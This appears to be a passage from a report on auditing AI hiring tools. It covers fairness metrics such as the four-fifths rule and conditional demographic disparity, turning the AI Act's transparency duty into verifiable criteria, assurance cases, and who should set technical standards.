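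Software has spread the mistake. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested the 80 per cent threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, including false positive rates, and presented a result between 80 and 125 per cent to users as a "pass" in the audit. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold by design, but at least one data scientist who looked for one there then copied the 80 per cent figure from IBM's toolkit.

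Recent research has not entirely resolved the confusion between fairness metrics and legal standards. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that the technical literature often equates disparate impact with unequal outcomes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" in the United States.

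That description is now even harder to defend. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC has approved a final rule rescinding its selection guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026, and that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The Supreme Court may change that. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October that a case about disparate-impact liability was on its way to the Court. New York City still requires employers to publish impact ratios under Local Law 144.

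### Why EU equality law resists a formula

The EU never had an equivalent of the four-fifths guideline. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed the case law of the Court of Justice and national courts and found no consistent threshold for a "particular disadvantage". Judges use phrases such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively", and rarely rely on statistics.

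Wachter and colleagues call this approach contextual equality, and argue that it is mostly deliberate. The tolerable disparity may depend on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and whether it continues an old injustice in the country concerned. The choice of comparison group is also debatable. In one case, a German foundation gave scholarships only to people who had passed the German state law examination. The Court of Justice saw no indirect ethnic discrimination, because nothing showed that the condition affected one ethnic group more than others. A Swedish court accepted that an employer's language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found it justified. A developer who hard-coded either court's approach would be making a decision that belongs to judges and legislators.

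One drawback of this flexibility is that, in many judgments, courts implicitly use a test that Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance, under which a practice is suspect if the protected group makes up most of the people it harms. This works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. At a company with 100 white and 10 black employees, for example, a decision that harms all 10 black employees passes the test if it also harms 10 white employees, because black employees are then not a majority of those harmed.

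Their alternative is conditional demographic disparity. The auditor picks attributes that might legitimately explain a difference, such as qualifications, and compares only people who share them. For people with attributes *R*, let *A* be the protected group's share of those who succeeded and *D* its share of those who failed. There is a disparity if *D* is greater than *A*, or equivalently, if the protected group had a lower success rate than everyone else with those attributes.

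The main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which statisticians studied in 1975. The university had admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. In published figures for six departments, women made up 32 per cent of those admitted and 46 per cent of those rejected. The impact ratio for these departments is about 0.70, so they would have failed the four-fifths test.

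Within departments, however, the gap mostly disappears. Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six and a slightly lower one in the other two. Half of the men had applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7 per cent of the women.

Conditioning on department explains where the gap came from, but not whether it was acceptable. One might reasonably ask why the university offered so few places in the subjects that women chose. Choosing *R* is therefore a legal judgement, and a company that chooses its own *R* can explain away much of a disparity. Wachter and colleagues would leave that judgement to the courts. They offer the measure as standard evidence of the size of a disparity and set no pass mark.

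### The case for a number

A flexible standard is less attractive to the people who have to comply with it. A hiring manager cannot find out what "considerably more" means without a lawsuit, but can calculate an impact ratio in a few minutes. A regulator can run the same calculation on thousands of employers and investigate those with the lowest ratios first. Kaplow makes this argument for rules, and it has some force here because ranking CVs is now common and fairly uniform. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* describes four-fifths calculations as part of the compliance systems that employers have already built.

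A fixed threshold also makes a poor result harder to excuse, because a company that has already agreed to a minimum of 0.80 can't easily argue that 0.60 is fine. If the law leaves the metric open, a company can calculate several and report the most favourable one. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that contextual flexibility could turn into "runaway subjectivity" that helps would-be discriminators.

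A threshold has to suit what is being measured. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) sets out a test that compares how often different versions of a CV stay on a shortlist. An impact ratio of at least 0.80 is a pass, one between 0.70 and 0.80 calls for investigation, and anything lower is a fail. The middle band is a good idea because it leads to further inquiry instead of a verdict. The pass mark is more doubtful, because the four-fifths guideline tolerated some difference between groups of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. If two versions of a CV differ only in a detail that signals race or sex, their qualifications are identical, and it is hard to see why an auditor should accept a shortlisting rate that is 20 per cent lower for one of them.

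### Small samples

Thresholds are unreliable when few people apply. In a smaller version of the example, with 10 applicants per group, the tool recommends five from group A and three from group B. The impact ratio is still 0.60, but Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 65 per cent that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. One more recommendation for group B would raise the ratio to 0.80 and change the result from a clear fail to a pass.

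With the original 100 per group, that probability is below 1 per cent, so chance is a poor explanation. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.42 to 0.84, so the auditor can be confident that a gap exists, but not quite that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool recommends 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 48 per cent of 10,000 women, the difference is significant, yet the impact ratio is 0.96. A judge has to decide whether a two-point gap is serious enough to matter in law.

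Conditional demographic disparity needs even more data, because each added attribute divides the applicants into smaller groups. One of the six Berkeley departments had only 25 female applicants. A court can still use documents and witnesses when there is this little data.

### Overlapping groups

Metrics can also miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose 100 black women, 100 black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply, and the tool recommends 20, 40, 40 and 20 of them. The selection rate is 30 per cent for women, men, black applicants and white applicants alike, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both a perfect 1.0. Yet black women are only half as likely to be recommended as black men or white women.

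An auditor who tries to solve this by testing every combination of characteristics is likely to find problems that aren't there. If a fair tool has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, and the auditor runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Splitting groups can also help a company pass the negative dominance test, because a small subgroup is unlikely to make up most of the people harmed. Wachter and colleagues call this tactic "divide and conquer". The auditor should therefore decide which combinations to test before seeing the results, which requires some knowledge of who has faced discrimination in the field.

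### Missing data

No group metric works if the auditor does not know who belongs to which group. In the original example, the tool rejected 69 applicants from group B. If 30 of them had left the question about group membership blank, the auditor would see 31 recommendations among 70 known group B applicants. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.85, and the tool would pass.

Such data may become scarcer in the United States. The EEOC has voted to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). It had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Because the reports covered employees, not applicants, an auditor could never assess a hiring tool from them alone, but could use them to decide where to look. Some state laws may still require employers to collect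 the information, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

Courts can sometimes find discrimination without statistics. A ban on beards obviously disadvantages Sikh men, and the Court of Justice needed no figures to rule against an employer that had announced it would not hire immigrants. But with a CV-ranking model there is no such announcement, and the patterns it has learned may not resemble any familiar prejudice. Wachter and colleagues accept that intuition is a poor guide to such systems, so missing data is as much of a problem for their approach as for a fixed threshold.

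Employers also lack data on who is qualified, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. True positive rates, false positive rates and precision depend on that data, but selection rates do not. A developer may use past hiring decisions instead, which can build old discrimination into the test. Adjusting the data may not help. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data so that base rates were equal. The result seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

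### What a metric leaves open

With enough data, a metric can show that a gap exists, how large it is and whether chance could plausibly explain it. In the EU, this may be enough to shift the burden of proof, as it was in the Dutch case against Meta, but it is not enough to decide whether the legal standard is met. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) concludes that statistical parity "neither establishes nor excludes discrimination", because a court still has to assess whether there is a particular disadvantage.

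The biggest gap is that a fairness metric doesn't establish what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, regards this as the central question for any screening device under US civil rights law. In the example, the apparently strong defence of equal error rates depends on the claim that only 30 applicants in group B are qualified. Suppose "qualified" includes having a degree, and 20 of the other 70 could do the job well without one. If the tool recommended two of those 20, counting all 20 as qualified lowers its true positive rate for group B to 26 out of 50, or 52 per cent, against 80 per cent for group A, even though its recommendations haven't changed. An auditor would need to study the job, probably with help from an occupational psychologist, to know which figure to believe.

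A tool can also pass every test in this section and still break the law. The CV-ranking tool, for example, deducts points for career breaks, which 60 of the 200 women and 16 of the 200 men have taken. If it shortlists half of the applicants without a break and a quarter of those with one, it shortlists 85 women and 96 men. The impact ratio is then 0.89, and the difference is not statistically significant. If the auditor conditions on career breaks, the disparity disappears, because men and women with the same history have the same chance of being shortlisted.

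Yet the deduction falls mainly on women, and the employer may have no good reason for it. The auditor could run the same 400 CVs without the deduction and count how many more women reach the shortlist, which would help show whether a less harmful alternative exists. If the alternative were slightly worse at predicting performance, a court would still have to decide how much accuracy the employer must give up.

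## How is an open-ended legal duty turned into criteria an auditor can check?

Before an auditor can test the CV-ranking tool against Article 13 of the AI Act, somebody has to turn "sufficiently transparent" into statements that evidence can confirm or refute. When the Act was still a proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) asked the EU to translate more of its vague concepts into verifiable criteria itself, in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*. The final text still uses words like "sufficiently", and most of the harmonised standards are unfinished, so for now auditors largely have to write their own criteria.

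### What makes a criterion suitable

Accountants already have a test for criteria. ISAE 3000, the technical standard that distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance, requires five qualities, which Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, list. Applied to the CV-ranking tool, they mean roughly the following:

- **Relevance.** A criterion should help the people who rely on the audit. A minimum of 20 pages for the manual would not help them, because a long manual can still be useless to recruiters.
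- **Completeness.** The criteria together should cover everything that could change those people's minds. A set that dealt with the manual but ignored the screen on which recruiters see the scores would be incomplete.
- **Reliability.** Different auditors who apply a criterion to the same evidence should get much the same result. "The manual is clear" fails this test.
- **Neutrality.** A criterion should not favour a particular result, as it would if the provider chose only the easiest questions to ask recruiters.
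- **Understandability.** Someone who reads the audit report should be able to tell what a pass means.

Achieving all five is hard. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether recruiters understand the scores, which is highly relevant, though they will agree on an irrelevant detail such as the number of pages in a manual. Lam and colleagues point out that auditors may be liable for giving false assurance, which gives them a reason to prefer whatever criteria are easiest to defend.

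### Does the criterion measure the right thing?

Social scientists have the same problem when they measure something they cannot observe directly, such as poverty or intelligence. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such a thing a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures its intended construct. For an auditor, the construct is whatever the legislators wanted to secure, and the question is whether the criterion measures that or something easier to measure.

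In one example, US hospitals used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many of these programs used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs. In one such program, only 18 per cent of the patients selected for extra help were black. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately could have passed it.

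Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. An auditor might propose counting the CV-ranking tool as transparent if 90 per cent of recruiters say in a survey that they understand the scores.

| Aspect | Question | The survey criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Probably, since few people would be surprised by a high figure |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because it leaves out whether recruiters know the tool's limits |
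| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other trusted measures? | The auditor could compare it with answers to factual questions |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | It may measure self-confidence |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? | Recruiters who claim to understand should make fewer mistakes |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people would expect of the construct? | The figure should rise after good training |
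| Consequential validity | What happens when people start to use the measure? | Vendors may try to reassure recruiters instead of informing them |

Self-reports are a weak basis for a criterion. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both sexes overstated their height, but men did so more often and by larger amounts. If experienced recruiters similarly overstate their understanding, a survey of a firm's senior staff will make the tool look better than it is.

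Jacobs and Wallach regard construct validity as a matter of degree that takes critical reasoning to establish, so an auditor cannot treat it as a yes-or-no item on a checklist. They also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about values. Two auditors who agree that recruiters must understand score gaps may disagree about whether to test this with a quiz or a practical exercise, and a pilot study could settle that. More data would not settle a disagreement about whether transparency is mainly for the recruiter's convenience or is there to protect applicants.

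The comparison with social science has a limit. A researcher with a new measure of poverty can check it against an established one, but auditors have no established measure of "sufficiently transparent". At best, they can compare their criteria with the purpose of the legal article.

### Starting from the law or from the risk

Lam and colleagues derive their criteria from the text of a law. In their "criterion audit", an independent outside auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions, all of which it must meet to count as compliant. The auditor first learns how the system works and what testing the company has done. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view before checking that the documents are accurate, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a verdict on each criterion and an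 overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate recording the outcome.

All of them work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, and their main example is New York City's Local Law 144. The law explicitly requires only an analysis of disparate impact, but their list has 14 criteria. Eight concern that analysis, three whether somebody at the audited company is accountable for bias, and three whether that company has assessed the tool's risks. They argue that an auditor cannot trust the figures without knowing how carefully the company produced them. For instance, if a risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the company's selection rate takes page position into account.

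The criteria are more specific than the law, but auditors still need judgement to apply them. One requires a clear definition of a positive outcome for the candidate, and the auditor must decide whether an interview or a job offer is more appropriate. Another requires "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", which two auditors could interpret as differently as Article 13 itself.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) starts from what could go wrong. Its AI Assessment Catalog, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor works through the catalog in five steps.

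1. Rate the damage that a failure could cause in each of these areas as low, medium or high. The assessor can skip any area with a low rating, except reliability, which always needs checking.
2. Identify the specific risks in the remaining areas, and state how much risk would be acceptable.
3. Choose criteria for deciding whether the system stays within that limit, with numerical targets where possible.
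4. Collect evidence of what the developer has done about the data, the model, the surrounding software and the system's operation.
5. Judge whether the evidence meets the criteria, and weigh any gaps against each other.

The catalogue contains no minimum scores, because a threshold that suits one product would be too lax or too strict for another. A mistake matters less in software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. The developer or assessor therefore has to choose each target and justify it.

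At the end, the assessor also has to judge whether a system that misses a criterion should still pass. They may accept a gap if it is reasonably small and a trade-off makes it unavoidable, as when a fuller explanation would help attackers. This discretion is sensible, but it gives the provider of a CV-ranking tool an incentive to present every gap in its instructions as a security measure.

### Grades and levels

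If every provider sets its own targets, buyers cannot easily compare products. VDE (2022), a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, wanted a label like the one on household appliances, with grades from A to G for qualities such as transparency and fairness. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the details, using a model of values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO) adapted from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020).

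A value is a general concern, such as transparency. A criterion describes part of what would fulfil that value, such as documentation of the data sets. An indicator is a more specific question, such as whether the provider has documented where the data came from. The observables are the possible answers, each with a grade. To get an A, the provider needs structured data sheets detailing who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it afterwards. A provider with no documentation gets the lowest grade.

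Hauschke and Hildebrandt accept that nobody can deduce the lower levels of the model from the higher ones, so the result depends on judgment even though it looks objective. Somebody has to decide that documenting data is part of transparency, and that a structured data sheet deserves a better grade than a loose description. They also leave it to companies, users and governments to set a minimum grade. A CV-ranking tool could earn an A for its data sheets even if recruiters didn't understand its scores.

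A later German scheme does set a minimum. The OECD's *MISSION KI* page describes a voluntary quality standard from November 2025 that draws on both the VDE model and the Fraunhofer catalogue. It has grades from A to D, and the required grade depends on how much protection the application needs. A high need requires an A. The scheme produces a pass or a fail but does not quantify the remaining risk. It is meant for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, and the CV-ranking tool is above that threshold.

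The engineering association IEEE took a different approach in its transparency standard, IEEE 7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. At level 3, the robot can explain what it has just done, and at level 4 it can answer questions about what it would do in other circumstances. Level 5 is undefined. The assessor only has to check whether each feature is present.

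Deciding which level a product needs is harder, and the draft leaves that to an ethical risk assessment. In a worked example, the fictional maker of a vacuum robot for hospitals stops at level 2 for users, because the robot has so few behaviours that there is little to explain. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that saying only that a product is "compliant" would be misleading.

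Checking whether a tool has a feature gives consistent results, but shows little about whether the feature helps users. If the CV-ranking tool had a button that explained each score, it would probably reach level 3 for users, even though recruiters could still misread the explanation. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, so a tool could go up a level and leave its users worse off. The groups also fit hiring poorly, because a rejected applicant is not a user of the tool and has more at stake than a bystander.

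### Assurance cases

An assurance case shows how the assessor reasoned from the evidence to the verdict, which a grade or level does not. Safety engineers use assurance cases to argue that a system is acceptable for a particular use. The author divides a main claim into sub-claims that would together establish it, then supports each one with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is good enough. The second half of the Fraunhofer procedure produces something similar, which Poretschkin and colleagues call a "safeguarding argumentation".

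The main advantage of such a case is that a critic can challenge a particular step. For example, a critic may accept that 17 of 20 recruiters answered a quiz correctly but deny that people who pass a quiz will behave sensibly with 400 applications and a deadline. Deciding whether the sub-claims together establish the main claim takes judgement. The provider often writes the case and wants it to succeed, so an auditor should look first for missing sub-claims.

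### Criteria for the CV-ranking tool

An assurance case for the CV-ranking tool would begin with the purpose given in Recital 72 and the wording of Article 13, which requires enough transparency "to enable" deployers to interpret and use the output. The deployer is legally the employer, but recruiters read the scores. They need to know what a score measures, how big a gap between two candidates must be to be meaningful, and which applicants the tool scores less reliably, but not how the model works internally.

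The word "enable" also affects the criteria. Failing a tool because recruiters ignored the instructions would be harsh, since the provider cannot force them to read them, but testing only specialists would be too lenient. A reasonable compromise is to test ordinary recruiters after giving them the instructions and as much time as an employer normally would.

The main claim is then that such recruiters can interpret the scores and use them appropriately. It might have five sub-claims.

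| Sub-claim | Indicator | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions correctly describe what affects the score | Effect of features the instructions leave out | The auditor changes one feature of a CV at a time | No omitted feature shifts the score by more than the margin of error |
| The instructions give the correct margin of error | Gaps between two versions of the same CV | The auditor runs 200 CVs, each in two layouts | 95% of gaps fall within the stated margin |
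| Recruiters apply the margin | Share who treat scores of 82 and 74 as a tie | A shortlisting exercise | 90% of recruiters |
| Recruiters allow for less reliable scores | Share who read the full CV of someone with a career break before rejecting them | The same exercise | 90% of recruiters |
| The instructions stay correct after updates | Share of updates that the provider retests | The provider's records | Every update that changes scores |

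The second sub-claim concerns test–retest reliability, which Jacobs and Wallach use to mean that a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. They mention a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Suppose changing the layout of a CV makes its score vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, the gap between the scores of two equally good CVs has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. About 95 per cent of such gaps will be smaller than 1.96 × 3 × √2, or about 8.3 points.

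Recruiters should therefore treat 82 and 74 as a tie, because layout alone could plausibly explain the difference. This margin covers only random error, so even a 20-point gap, which would be too large for layout to explain, might have little to do with who would be better at the job.

The 90 per cent threshold needs a reason too. Suppose two recruiters review every shortlist, and either can correct a mistake. If each has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the gap, and their mistakes are independent, both will misread it on 1 per cent of the shortlists where it matters. With a threshold of 80 per cent, that could rise to 4 per cent. So 90 per cent is defensible if an uncorrected mistake on one in 100 of those shortlists is acceptable.

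The two recruiters have read the same instructions, so they may tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the figure would be 10 in 100. An employer with only one recruiter would need a threshold of 99 per cent to get the same protection as from two recruiters who err independently. This illustrates why Poretschkin and colleagues do not set a single threshold for all products.

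The auditor also has to allow for chance. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of all recruiters would pass, the auditor needs 96 out of 100 recruiters to answer correctly. A sample of 20 would be too small even if every recruiter in it passed, because that would happen about 12 per cent of the time with a true pass rate of 90 per cent.

The auditor must still judge whether one uncorrected mistake in 100 is "sufficiently transparent", and should state that judgement in the report. An employer might think this rate excellent, while an applicant who lost a job because of such a mistake might not. The list of sub-claims can also be challenged. For example, recruiters must know which jobs a tool was not designed for to use it appropriately, and none of the five sub-claims covers this.

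### When an audit follows the wording but misses the aim

Auditors of forensic DNA software already have a detailed technical standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how well it works. Forensic labs use probabilistic genotyping software on samples that may contain several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if they did not. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, report that 91 US labs use it.

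Each lab must test the software before using it in criminal cases. In 2020, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a technical standard for these tests. Jin and colleagues interpret its aim as having each lab find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, and use it only on those. Courts have excluded results because a sample fell outside the range the lab had tested. At least one court has also treated compliance with ASB 018 as a reason to admit the evidence.

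Jin and colleagues found five test reports on STRmix in a public repository, totaling more than 280 pages from four labs. They listed every requirement in ASB 018 that contains the word "shall", gave ambiguous ones the most permissive reading, and searched each report for passages that could satisfy them. All five reports passed, but when the researchers compared them with the aims of ASB 018, they found shortcomings at every stage, from the scope of the tests to the write-up.

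Two labs gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst would not know in a real case. Yet in one of the New York reports, analysts had underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. ASB 018 requires labs to "address" accuracy in one clause and to evaluate the analyst's inputs in another, so a lab can comply with both without measuring how an analyst's mistakes affect accuracy.

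ASB 018 also defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications", but does not require labs to write any. The Maryland State Police lab found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected" without having defined acceptable error rates. None of the five reports described an error as unacceptable or used the errors to rule out a type of sample.

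ASB 018 left the amount of testing just as open, since it calls for "sufficient" studies without defining the word. To check whether repeated runs gave consistent results, the Maryland lab used one four-person sample, while a New York lab used eight samples with two to five contributors. Test samples must also represent the lab's real casework, but no lab had stated which samples it intended to analyse, and ASB 018 did not require labs to. Jin and colleagues therefore had to accept general remarks, such as a statement that the software was "fit for its intended purpose in the lab".

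The study does not show that the labs exploited loopholes. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others are older than that standard. The researchers also deliberately chose a lenient reading, so a strict inspector might fail some of the reports. Five reports on one product are a small sample, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. But the study mainly examined what the wording allows, and a few examples are enough to show that. The older reports arguably make the finding worse, because they suggest that labs could comply with the new standard without changing their practices.

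Something similar could happen with Article 13. Suppose a technical standard required providers to "address the accuracy of scores" and "consider how users interpret them". A provider could comply with both requirements by publishing an accuracy figure and holding one meeting about users, without anyone finding out whether recruiters treat scores of 82 and 74 as a tie.

### How precise should criteria be?

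Lam and colleagues warn that if a law is too broad, an audit under it may not change anything, and if it is too restrictive, auditors end up working through a checklist that misses the law's purpose. They think Local Law 144 has the second problem, because it goes into detail about publishing impact ratios but does not require anyone to reduce the bias those ratios reveal.

Jin and colleagues suggest a way between the two. They would have a technical standard specify who must do each task, the minimum work involved, and the intermediate steps that people tend to skip, rather than set one acceptable error rate for every lab. Under ASB 018, a lab would have to write down which samples it intends to analyse and what would count as a failure, but it could still choose its own range and limit.

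This seems the most promising approach for Article 13 as well. Before testing, the provider of the CV-ranking tool would have to state the margin of error, the share of recruiters who must apply it correctly, and the reason for choosing that share. The required share could vary between products, but the provider could not lower it after seeing a disappointing result.

Precise criteria have drawbacks even in this form. Small companies would have to pay for more testing, and some providers would treat the written reasons as a formality. Companies can also design a product around published criteria, a risk that Lam and colleagues acknowledge for their own list. Criteria also go out of date. For example, a margin of error for scores would be useless for a tool that writes a paragraph about each applicant instead of scoring them.

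A more serious problem is that a provider could choose a 60 per cent threshold from the start and give a plausible reason for it. Lam and colleagues warn that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, and that little currently prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass. Unless someone other than the provider and its auditor has the authority to reject the figure, 60 per cent could become the working definition of "sufficiently transparent".

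## Who decides what the standard requires?

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking tool declares its scores "sufficiently transparent" because 60 per cent of recruiters can interpret them. Legislators, a regulator, a court, a standards body or an auditor might want to set a higher figure, and each has a reasonable claim to do so, but for now the provider's figure would probably stand.

### Legislators, regulators and courts

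Legislators have the best democratic claim to decide what the standard requires. Deciding how many recruiters may misread a score partly means deciding how much risk job applicants should bear, and voters can remove politicians who decide badly. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks the EU to write laws that leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. It also wants the Commission to check that new bills do not delegate lawmaking to those bodies.

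Legislators know little about individual products and are slow to correct their mistakes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems will start to apply to recruitment tools in December 2027. Any figure set in the original proposal would have been more than six years old when it took effect.

A regulator can compare many products and revise its advice more quickly. If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the AI Act allows the European Commission to write its own technical requirements, known as common specifications. Providers who follow these get the same legal benefit as they would from following harmonised standards. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to write any but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The main objection to common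 specifications is that the Commission would be deciding the content of a law it also helps to enforce. If it issues guidance instead, a court can disagree with that guidance.

Courts have the final say on what the law means, and neither side pays them. But they can act only when somebody brings a case, often years after the harm. Napolitano writes that "people cannot contest what they cannot see," and a rejected applicant is unlikely to sue over a threshold she has never heard of.

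### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act gives most of these bodies a part. It borrows a method that the EU has used for product safety since 1985, in which legislation contains only the "essential requirements" and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. For high-risk AI systems, this works as follows:

1. The Act sets the goal, such as sufficient transparency in Article 13.
2. The Commission asks two private organisations, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. Its request covers ten areas, including transparency, data quality and human oversight.
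3. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts them. Commission officials attend and advise, but they do not vote or write the text.
4. The Commission reviews each finished document and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard, which gives providers that follow it a "presumption of conformity".

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the product does not comply. The presumption would not protect an employer if an applicant sued for sex discrimination, because her claim would rest on a different law.

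Providers of recruitment tools and most other Annex III systems assess their own products. Biometric systems are the main exception. According to Napolitano, a provider can even declare that its system is not high-risk. Self-assessment is practical because the provider knows the product best and can retest it after every update without waiting for an outside body. But a provider with a launch date and a disappointing test result has an incentive to judge the results leniently.

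The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission had rejected an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose because its concept of risk and its objectives differed from those of the Act.

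CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. An auditor could therefore use EN 18286 to check whether the CV-ranking tool's provider has a proper procedure for updating its instructions. The standard would help much less in deciding whether recruiters understand those instructions.

### What the draft on bias leaves to the provider

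A draft technical standard on bias, prEN 18283, deals more directly with what providers must achieve. It is meant to support Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data and bias, and CEN and CENELEC opened it for public comment in October 2026, so it may still change. In Napolitano's account, a provider would have to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age;
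- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
- decide how much error to tolerate before running any tests;
- record all of this in a "bias profile", which forms part of the technical documentation.

The provider must then test the data and the system's output and show that the system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until somebody finds a fault. Testing the system's real-world effects is recommended but not required.

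Setting the tolerance in advance stops a provider from relaxing it after a disappointing result, but the choice of metric can still determine the result before testing begins. The earlier hypothetical tool had equal true positive rates but selection rates of 52 and 31 per cent. With a tolerance of five percentage points, it would pass on true positive rates and fail on selection rates, and a provider could write a respectable justification for using either metric.

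StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* reproduces the draft's abstract, which includes in its scope bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A deduction for career breaks may harm women and still be what the provider and the employer want. The draft probably covers such cases, since it tells providers to start from the Charter's list. But the wording makes it easier for a provider to treat bias as a departure from its design, even though the design itself may be biased.

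Applicants will not see the bias profile, which stays between the provider and the authorities. Some of it may deserve confidentiality, such as details of the training data. The metric and the tolerance seem to have less reason to be secret, because knowing that a provider accepts a five-point gap would not help anybody cheat the tool. If providers published those two choices, a trade union or an equality body could object to them before thousands of people had applied for jobs.

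### Can a standards body settle questions of rights?

Engineers on a standards committee are well qualified to define a test that two laboratories can repeat, but they have no special authority to decide whether a five-point gap between men and women is tolerable. Nobody elected them, and most of the people affected will never know the committee exists.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI and that JTC 21 published neither its minutes nor its members' affiliations. Secrecy matters more here than in an ordinary trade association because harmonised standards have legal effects. The Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott* judgment. In 2024, it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the finished texts, but it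 did not say whether the public could also see how a committee had arrived at them.

In its reply, the Commission argued that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of the resulting standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The EU funds consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups to take part in standardisation, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard.

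This answers only part of the complaint. A headcount does not show who writes the text, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. The Commission acknowledged that the groups it funds struggle with the length and cost of the process. A formal objection also comes late, after the document is cited in the Official Journal and providers have begun to rely on it.

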